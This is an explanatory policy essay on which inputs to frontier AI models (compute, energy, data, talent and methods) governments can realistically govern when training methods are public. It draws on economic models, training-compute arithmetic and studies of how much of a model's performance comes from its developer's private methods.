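# Which Inputs to Frontier AI Can Be Governed When the Methods Are Public

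## What goes into a frontier model and what it means to govern an input

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers run a very large amount of text, images and code through thousands of specialised chips, and the software develops its abilities in the process instead of being written line by line. Governments that want a say over who builds these models can govern the finished model or the inputs needed to make it. Many people in AI policy favour governing the inputs. They argue that because the methods are public, governments can still govern only chips, energy, data and skilled people. To judge that argument, readers need to know what each input does and what governing it would involve.

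### The inputs

The standard list of inputs to a frontier model is computing power, algorithms and data. Ben Buchanan called them the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. He described how they fit together: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computing power is usually called compute. The methods are the algorithms and the know-how to make them work.

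Buchanan's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. Its engineers assembled almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed a model with around 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word in a passage. Then they trained it for days on high-performance computers, adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. The learned numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it without repeating this work.

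*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds talent to the triad as a secondary input, because people have to put the other inputs together. The paper does not list electricity separately, but its figures show why others do. It puts the power draw of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, at more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. The largest sites now use as much power as small cities, according to *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits.

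### Training a model and running it

The developer produces the model's weights during training, then refines the model in further rounds, for instance using human ratings of its answers. Once the model is in use, each answer requires a new calculation, called inference. A developer trains a given model once and may run it billions of times.

Analysts measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. How long the run takes follows from simple division:

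$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{share of peak achieved}}$$

The largest publicly known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 chip peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a developer gets 30% of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 53,000 years to complete the run. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. To finish in nine months, a developer needs about 71,000 H100s working at once and about 90 megawatts of power to run them.

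Those chips also have to stay synchronized. Usually, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and calculates corrections to the weights. All the groups then combine their corrections before any of them starts the next step. A slow cable or a failed chip can delay the entire run, so developers have preferred to put the chips in one place.

That preference is weakening. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a Google method that lets separate groups of chips work longer between exchanges of data. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model, far smaller than GPT-3, across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds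 it technically feasible to spread a multi-gigawatt training run over dozens of sites thousands of kilometres apart.

The number of owners probably matters more to a regulator than the number of sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" only for runs in which one central entity coordinates distant pools of compute, and that entity still has to buy or rent every chip. Training over the internet on thousands of strangers' computers would be much harder to trace. This kind of training is growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* considers it unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade. Dispersed ownership is also an obstacle for would-be developers. Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, according to RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute*. By the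 arithmetic above, that would be enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, but the chips are in separate clusters too small for frontier work.

Inference has no such requirement. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips. Separate copies need not communicate with each other. Total inference compute becomes large because there are many users. Amazon's cloud business said inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload, but that figure is several years old and describes a company serving other people's models. The split can be quite different at a frontier developer. Epoch AI, working from press reports, attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 spending to research and training compute and $2.7 billion to inference.

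Even within the research share, most spending goes to work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company that learns from others which ideas work could in principle avoid much of that cost, although three companies are too few to show that followers do.

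The distinction between training and inference matters because legal compute thresholds count only training. Developers now also improve results at inference, by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to this technique. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but cannot govern what happens after training.

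### Rival and non-rival goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. A chip is rival because it performs a limited number of operations per second, and those used by one laboratory are unavailable to others. The training procedure in a published paper is non-rival, since a thousand laboratories can apply it at once without leaving less of it for anyone else.

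Economists call a good excludable if somebody can keep others from using it, whether or not the good is rival. A company's secret training method is non-rival, since a competitor's use would not stop the company's own, but the company can exclude competitors as long as nobody leaks it. Once the method is published, the company can no longer exclude them. Deleting the paper from its original website does little, because copies cost almost nothing to make and share.

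Of the other inputs, electricity is rival, and so are an engineer's working hours, though she can teach a colleague what she knows without losing it. Data and weights can be copied as easily as papers, and their owners can exclude others only by guarding the servers that hold them.

### Four properties and three capacities

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four of its properties, the first of which is detectability. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields, with large power connections and cooling systems. An owner could hide such a site underground or inside another industrial plant, at a cost. The greater difficulty is that a satellite image of a data centre does not show which computations it runs.

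Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, and quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chipmaking, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of advanced AI chips. The paper also puts Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre processors of the kind used in AI at more than 90%. That figure is probably the most outdated of these. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google-developed AI chips, called TPUs, by Broadcom doubled in one quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

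Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

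These ratings are the judgements of researchers who were making a case for governing compute, and they omit energy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also criticizes how policymakers have used such ratings, because the main policy instruments assume that hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

The four properties give a government a set of capacities. One is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A government might keep a register of chips, or require cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Rules that cover only the famous laboratories would miss much of the compute used for AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together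 probably used less than half.

Allocation means changing who gets the input. Governments widen access by giving academics time on public supercomputers, and restrict it by barring sales to another country. Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations of the rules. For example, a cloud provider could cut off a developer that skipped a required safety audit. More ambitious schemes would build the rule into the chip. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) describe chips that could form fast connections with only a few others, so that nobody could assemble them into a training cluster. No such chip existed when they wrote, and the longer paper calls all hardware-based enforcement ideas highly speculative.

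A government may be able to govern an input in one way but not in another. For example, it can learn a good deal about where AI researchers work from their publications and visas, but in a free society it has far less power to decide whom they work for.

### Replacement and collateral harm

An input that scores high on all four properties may still not be worth governing if developers can easily replace it or do without it. A company may be the only seller of something its customers do not need. Developers who cannot buy the best chips can link larger numbers of weaker ones or look for methods that need fewer operations, and a government under pressure can pay for its own supply chain. An input is a chokepoint, meaning a point where one party's refusal to supply it can stop another, only if it is needed, hard to replace and controlled by a few suppliers.

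The other test is how the control affects everyone else. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute can expose private data and trade secrets, that licences can protect incumbents, and that a power to switch off chips invites abuse. Compute still does fairly well on this test because AI chips are a small and distinct subset of all chips. In 2024, renting enough of them for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million, so a rule set at that level would affect large companies but not universities and start-ups. Electricity does worse because hospitals and households depend on the same grid. Controls on talent conflict with privacy and the freedoms of association and thought.

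### Four aims

How much control is enough depends on what the government wants. In this debate, the term "AI governance" often covers several aims that require very different things.

A government that wants to hold back a rival state needs only to keep a lead. Sastry and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute capability. The compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls each year, while the compute needed to reach the frontier rises, so a rival short of chips can keep improving and still stay behind. But a rival state also has a treasury, an intelligence service and years to find substitutes. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late-2025 interview given after he left government, Buchanan judged that leadership in compute gives the United States time but not safety.

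Keeping dangerous capabilities from small groups is an absolute aim, because it fails once a terrorist cell or criminal gang can run a sufficiently capable model, however far ahead the leading laboratories are by then. Small groups have little money but may not need much. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had released, with $200 and one processor. AlphaFold 2, a harmless and very useful system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, which is within reach of many organisations. Controls on large clusters can delay the first appearance of a capability but cannot recall copies of a model already in circulation.

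Overseeing domestic developers is the easiest aim because the government already has legal authority over them and mainly needs to know which companies to question and when. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A compute threshold like this can prompt oversight without the government withholding any chips. Ansari's ratings of twenty possible controls on inference show how much easier oversight is when the subject cooperates. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

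Slowing everyone is the most demanding aim. It requires either an agreement among all the states that could host frontier training or a refusal to sell by a supplier they would all struggle to replace. Heim and colleagues mention a milder version, in which a government or an alliance buys a large reserve of compute and adjusts the pace by releasing more or less of it. The reserve would have to be enormous, because Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling about every nine months. Slowing everyone would also cause the most collateral harm, because it would delay medical research and ordinary business as well as the frontier laboratories. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a halt to new sales would slow progress for a time but not stop it.

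## The argument that only compute, energy, data and talent remain

### Where the argument came from

The case for governing AI through its inputs began with hardware. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) complained that policy writing treated computing power as a mere trigger for progress. He looked at who designs and makes the chips, and concluded that hardware gives governments a firmer point of control than software or data because its production is more centralised and easier to monitor. He warned that this might not last, because researchers were trying to build systems that learn from a handful of examples and so need less computing power. He thought worries about access to chips might speed up their work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) repeats the warning, saying that compute is useful for governance now but is not guaranteed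 to remain so.

Ben Buchanan applied the point to rivalry between states. In his 2020 essay for Foreign Affairs, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he wrote that the policy debate focused on data and algorithms, where he thought China did well, and neglected the third part of his triad, computing power, which he saw as a source of leverage between nations. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he attributed much of his confidence to the scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves as its developer adds compute and data. He joined the White House in 2021, and by October 2022 he and a small group of colleagues had secured export controls on advanced chips. They justified the controls partly on the grounds that such chips were used in work on nuclear weapons and cryptology, so the argument about AI was never the policy's only basis.

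Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that methods are harder to govern than compute. Societies mostly rely on intellectual property law, contracts and criminal law to stop people from copying ideas, and these work badly across borders. A rule against using a published algorithm could burden companies that obey the law while foreign developers ignore it. But Sastry and colleagues did not think governing compute was enough, because small, specialised military models may pose major risks while using little compute. Governments will need other tools for those models.

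By 2025 a longer list was circulating. That January, OpenAI wrote in its Economic Blueprint, "Chips, data, energy and talent are the keys to winning on AI," and it repeated the list in an October letter to the White House science office (OpenAI, 2025). *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names the same inputs and finds that China may have the advantage in all of them except compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also credits Chinese laboratories with talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, but considers these irrelevant without enough compute. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would gain from the tighter chip controls it recommends.

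OpenAI and ARI mainly listed what the United States should build up, while Hwang, Buchanan, and Sastry and colleagues asked what a government can monitor or withhold. The argument that governments can act only on compute, energy, data and talent combines the first group's list with the second group's reasoning, and it is hard to find in full in any one source. The combination needs checking because a country can want more of something without being able to deny it to others.

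*The LLM Mirage* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation of why officials came to favour controls on compute. Export-control offices already know how to inspect and license physical objects, so officials ask how many chips a buyer has instead of the harder, contested question of which uses of AI are dangerous. This is a fair warning about motives, but chips could still be the right thing to control even if officials chose them because they are easy to count.

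### The premises

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The methods for building frontier models are public.
2. Nobody can withdraw public knowledge.
3. Frontier models also need compute, energy, data and talent, and governments can control these.
4. Frontier models need nothing else.

The conclusion is that governments wanting to act on inputs can act only on compute, energy, data and talent. This follows from the premises, but would not follow if any one of them were dropped.

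If the methods are partly secret, they go back on the list of governable inputs, because a government can require laboratories to guard them. How much the leading developers now withhold is a factual question, and Sastry and colleagues already expected them to disclose less than they once did. Published methods also belong on the list if governments can restrict knowledge after publication.

Even if governments cannot recall published methods, next year's methods are not yet public, and many are still undiscovered. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop new methods, so a limit on chips might slow the discovery of methods that no government could recall later.

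The premise about compute, energy, data and talent contains eight claims, since each of the four inputs has to be both necessary and controllable. If either claim about an input is false, that input drops off the list. If governments could control none of the inputs, they would have nothing left to govern, because the methods are public.

The argument depends on frontier models needing nothing else, an assumption that is easy to leave unstated. Money could be a fifth input, since Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories lack revenue and capital as well as chips, but money works by buying the other inputs. A government that restricts investment is mostly restricting chips and salaries indirectly.

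An existing trained model is a more serious candidate, because a developer can copy it or train on its outputs and avoid some of the original expense. Anthropic itself says the Chinese laboratories are close to the frontier partly because they distill American models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that there is no frontier AI without frontier compute, yet describes the models as infinitely replicable software. Both statements can be true if training the original model requires frontier compute but the developer who copies it can leave that expense to someone else.

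### Necessary inputs, chokepoints and governable inputs

The word "control" also obscures the differences between necessary inputs, chokepoints and governable inputs. An input is necessary if a developer cannot build the model without it. To be a chokepoint, it must also be hard to replace and come from only a few suppliers. An input is governable if an authority can see it, measure it, and grant or withhold it at an acceptable cost.

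Published training methods are necessary, since every developer uses them, but they can't be governed because no supplier or licensing office can cut off access. The archive of a single newspaper is governable, because a court can order a developer to stop using it, but the developer doesn't need it and will train on something else.

Heavy rare earths are a potential chokepoint that the United States cannot govern. ARI reports that China processed 99% of the world's supply as of 2023, and that data centres need rare earths for cooling-system magnets and some computing components. If China withheld them, the United States could only pay for processing plants elsewhere and wait for them to be built.

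An input can therefore be governable for one government and out of reach for another. Data centres need electricity, and an American regulator can refuse a grid connection to one in the United States. It has no power over a data centre in China, which has plenty of electricity of its own. The claim that governments "can control energy" may therefore be right about oversight at home but wrong about holding back a rival.

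### Why public methods can make compute matter more

If everybody has the same methods, developers differ only in their other inputs. The idea of effective compute makes this precise. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it:

$$E = A \times T$$

$T$ is training compute in FLOP and $A$ is the efficiency of the methods. $A$ doubles when a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes for its main calculation that a model's capabilities depend on compute and methods only through the product $A \times T$.

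Suppose a leader has 10²⁷ FLOP, a follower has 10²⁶, and both start with methods of efficiency 1. Someone then finds a method that triples efficiency.

| Who has the new method | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10 |
| Both, because it is public | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| Only the leader | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 30 |
| Only the follower | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 |

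If the leader publishes its method, the gap stays at tenfold, and the follower can close it only with more chips or a method of its own. Keeping the method secret widens the gap to thirtyfold, which helps the leader as much as tripling its compute would. A government that ignores methods because it believes they are public could therefore overlook a policy tool as powerful as a very large chip purchase.

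The unchanged ratio does not help a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of the follower's reach. Suppose that the capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. Before publication only the leader could reach it, and afterwards the follower can too, even though the leader's relative lead is the same.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how such ratios affect capability. They find that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. A tenfold compute advantage therefore corresponds to about 15 points, and a thirtyfold advantage to about 22. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025.

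*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that leads of this kind will matter less over time. Its model predicts that diminishing returns to scale could put frontier capabilities within reach of developers with little capital and compute. It suggests that regulators may then have to turn to data, algorithms and new research breakthroughs. The last two are methods, which the argument began by ruling out. A steady gain in index points per tenfold increase does not refute this, because each point may be worth less to users once models are good enough for most purposes.

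The simple formula also assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that it does not: methods for the initial stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. For an extreme case, they replace the product with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

so that a developer benefits from better methods only while it has the compute to exploit them. Count compute in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives the leader 10 and the follower 1, and again let the method's efficiency rise from 1 to 3. The leader's result rises from 10 to 30. The follower's stays at 1, because it has too little compute to use the improvement. In this case a published method produces the same thirtyfold gap as a secret one.

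The truth is presumably somewhere between the two formulas, and it may change over time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that methods may have favoured large scale because developers were building ever-larger clusters and had little incentive to find methods suited to smaller ones. A developer cut off from chips has that incentive, as Hwang foresaw.

### What happens when one input runs short

Withholding a necessary input does little good if developers can make up the shortage with more of the others. Economists study this with production functions, formulas that relate the quantities of inputs to output. A common one is the Cobb-Douglas function. With equal weights on compute ($K$), power ($P$), data ($D$) and talent ($L$), it is

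$$Y = K^{1/4} P^{1/4} D^{1/4} L^{1/4}$$

If a government halves a developer's compute, output falls to $(1/2)^{1/4}$, or 84%, of what it was. To restore output, the developer has to multiply each of the other three inputs by $x$, where $x^{3/4} = 2^{1/4}$. That gives $x = 2^{1/3}$, an increase of 26%.

The opposite case is strict complements, where output depends entirely on the scarcest input:

$$Y = \min(K, P, D, L)$$

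Halving compute now halves output, and no amount of extra power, data or talent restores it.

Economists place such cases on a scale called the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. Strict complements have a $\sigma$ of 0, and Cobb-Douglas has a $\sigma$ of 1. Above 1, inputs replace each other more easily still. The results for a $\sigma$ of one half, again with equal weights, show why the size of a restriction matters:

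| | Output after halving one input | Increase in the others that restores it | Output after cutting one input to a quarter | Increase in the others that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas ($\sigma = 1$) | 84% | 26% | 71% | 59% |
| Intermediate ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 80% | 50% | 57% | None is enough |
| Strict complements ($\sigma = 0$) | 50% | None is enough | 25% | None is enough |

In the intermediate case, a developer can work around losing half of an input but not three quarters of it. A government that saw a mild restriction fail could wrongly conclude that a severe one would fail too.

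Equal weights probably understate the importance of compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its weight. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* cites a press report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. If compute had a weight of 70% in the Cobb-Douglas function and the other inputs 10% each, halving compute would reduce output to 62% of its original level. The developer would need five times as much of every other input to restore it.

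### Which case is nearer the truth

ARI takes the strict view that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". That is close to right for chips and electricity, since a chip without power computes nothing, but it is less convincing for data and talent. Hwang described developers using compute in place of data, by letting robots practise in simulations or game-playing systems play against themselves. He also described them using compute to automate part of engineers' work designing models. In each case compute replaces another input, which helps explain why people who want to restrict an input usually choose compute.

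Developers short of compute mostly have to replace it with better methods. In the formula for effective compute, algorithmic improvements both multiply compute and substitute for it, since half the chips with methods twice as efficient give the same result. This contradicts Anthropic's description of them as a multiplier of compute and "not a substitute for it". Anthropic makes a stronger point when it adds that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements.

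Economists have tried to measure that last relationship, between compute and researchers' labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for frontier-scale experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow, they are strong complements, with $\sigma$ at about 0. Their data on wages and research compute are too thin to show which version is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

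Other work has not settled the question either. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate exists, although inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still calls the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks that make up AI research as complements, but its model omits shortages of compute for experiments and training.

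For the full list of inputs, the truth seems to lie between the two extremes. Withholding chips would probably do more damage than the equal-weights example implies but less than the strict view implies, particularly if the developer has years to adjust. The estimates for compute and labour don't measure how easily developers could make up for a shortage of data or power.

The answer could change as AI takes over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better methods produce more capable AI, which helps find better methods. They say the loop could be weakened by shortages of human researchers, data, or compute for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. Replacing people with AI would therefore ease the talent shortage but increase demand for chips.

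They also estimate how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. The loop's strength is the product of three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because the efficiency of methods and the effort spent on research have both been roughly tripling each year. The second is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the capabilities index, and the third is the 6.5 points from the scaling relationship. Progress keeps accelerating if the product exceeds 1, which requires each extra point to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

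Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. They base this on reports from Anthropic engineers that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. They think the engineers very likely overestimated their productivity, but also that the gain per point is rising. If the gain is below the threshold, progress with a fixed stock of chips and researchers would continue but slow down. If it is above the threshold, progress would speed up even if a government had stopped every new chip from reaching the developer.

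## How much of the method is public

The argument starts from the premise that the methods for building frontier models are public. Many are, but developers also know things they keep to themselves or have never written down.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Published methods are open to anyone who can read the papers. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, and developers around the world have built on it since.

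Outsiders can infer other methods from a released model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company said little about how it had trained o1, but rivals could see from the product that the approach worked and what to aim for. If a developer also releases the weights, outsiders can read much of the model's design from the files.

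Firms keep some methods secret. Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws are formulas for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data.

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing the work and cannot easily write down. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, illustrates how engineers acquire it. During training, the model's error kept jumping. The engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and resumed, but the jumps returned. They noticed that extreme values in certain layers always accompanied the jumps, and that the mechanism for choosing which parts of the network process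 each word seemed to make those values worse. Making that choice with a slightly older copy of the weights worked, as did capping the extreme values. DeepSeek published both fixes, although it cannot yet explain why they work. Other developers can copy them, but will have less experience to draw on when their own runs fail in a new way.

A method can spread between groups quite quickly. Shlegeris dates the work behind o1 to November 2023 at the latest, so OpenAI had it to itself for at least ten months. Once OpenAI released o1, rivals could infer the general idea. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a recipe for training its own reasoning model, R1.

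### What developers disclose

DeepSeek discloses far more about its methods than the leading American laboratories do. Its report on V4-Pro, the larger of the two models, gives the number of layers (61), the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers (1.6 trillion), and how many of them are active at a time (49 billion). It names the procedure that adjusts the weights and gives the size of the adjustments at each stage of training. It also says that the model trained on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, so an outsider can estimate the compute used in the main training stage:

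$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

DeepSeek is much vaguer about its data. Its report lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers, but does not identify the sources or give the amount taken from each. A reader could copy the model's design but would have to assemble their own training text. Such omissions help explain why DeepSeek scored only 32 out of 100, and Alibaba 26, in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), even though both companies release weights. The index also covers matters that have little to do with methods, such as how people use the models.

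American laboratories often withhold even basic facts about their models. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes their training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. In the Stanford index, OpenAI, Google and xAI were among six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture.

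Some evidence suggests that companies have become more secretive, but the trend is hard to measure. The average score in the Stanford index fell by 17 points in 2025, to 41, but Stanford CRFM also made several of its criteria stricter that year, which may explain part of the fall. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a 14% fall since 2020 in the share of papers with industry funding, but suggests that companies may be publishing more through their own channels. Paper counts are also a crude measure of secrecy, because a company can publish hundreds of minor results while withholding the one its rivals most want.

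DeepSeek's results give a rough idea of how far its less secretive approach can take a developer. The company estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best released American models in reasoning. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that leading models spend months inside the companies before release, so DeepSeek was probably further behind the best models that existed at the time.

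### How much private methods are worth

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from methods that its developer keeps private. They recorded the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects.

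They then used a regression, a statistical technique, to divide the differences in scores among three possible causes: the model's training compute, the period in which it was released, and the company that made it. If later models score higher with the same compute, the regression attributes the gain to methods that the whole industry shares. If one company's models consistently score higher than others with the same compute and release period, it attributes the difference to that company's "secret sauce". It attributes any remaining difference to the individual model.

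The regression uses log-odds instead of raw scores, because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve. For a score $y$ between 0 and 1, the log-odds are $\ln(y/(1-y))$. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Models from the latest period, which began in mid-2024, had log-odds 0.69 higher than otherwise similar models from the earliest, which ended in September 2023. Dividing the second number by the first converts the gain from better methods into an equivalent increase in compute:

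$$10^{\,0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$$

Shared improvements in methods were therefore equivalent to as much as 7.5 times more compute. By the same conversion, DeepSeek had a 2.3-fold advantage over a reference group of small developers, and Microsoft had a 60.5-fold advantage. The widest difference between developers was about 61-fold. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

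Across all 809 models, the developer's identity explained 14–18% of the differences in performance and compute explained 32%. Nearly half remained unexplained. Compute mattered much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the top models' performance to it. By their figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the latest period of their data, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the earliest. The extra compute alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared methods added 0.7 and company advantages 0.3, but GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3.

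Better methods helped small models more than large ones. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, with shared and private improvements contributing about equally. This may be the study's most important result for governments worried about small groups reaching a fixed level of ability.

The frontier result supports the case for governing compute, but it is less certain than the headline figure suggests. The data end in March 2025 and come mainly from one benchmark, although a mathematics test gave similar results. The researchers also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. The study therefore largely leaves out the reasoning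 methods that developers have adopted since late 2024.

Some of the compute figures are also doubtful. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the researchers used estimates from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. These imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for the later Grok 4, the largest publicly known run. As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's figures, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model. They put its compute at roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3, is only 4 × 10²⁴. The study seems to have counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of the 37 billion active at a time, which would account for the difference. If so, the check exaggerates the role of compute and the study underrates DeepSeek's methods.

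A separate regression on the 61 larger models from major developers also gives methods more weight. There, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, while the gain over time was 0.80. The conversion used above then puts shared progress at about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on so few models.

The study is even less informative about how valuable the leading laboratories' secrets are. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest company advantages, but they did not make the strongest models. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the margins of error are so wide that the true advantage over small developers could be zero or very large. "Secret sauce" also covers more than methods, since a company may do better with better data or a larger model to use as a teacher.

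The safest conclusion is that developers needed a great deal of compute to reach the frontier in those years, whatever their methods. Private methods could still determine which of two companies with similar numbers of chips is ahead.

### How quickly rivals catch up

A secret method is worth less if competitors soon work it out themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that part of the difficulty in developing a method is knowing what is possible. Once one laboratory succeeds, others become willing to put effort into the same idea.

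Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Even if it is true, OpenAI's lead was longer than two weeks, because it had been working on the method for many months before the announcement.

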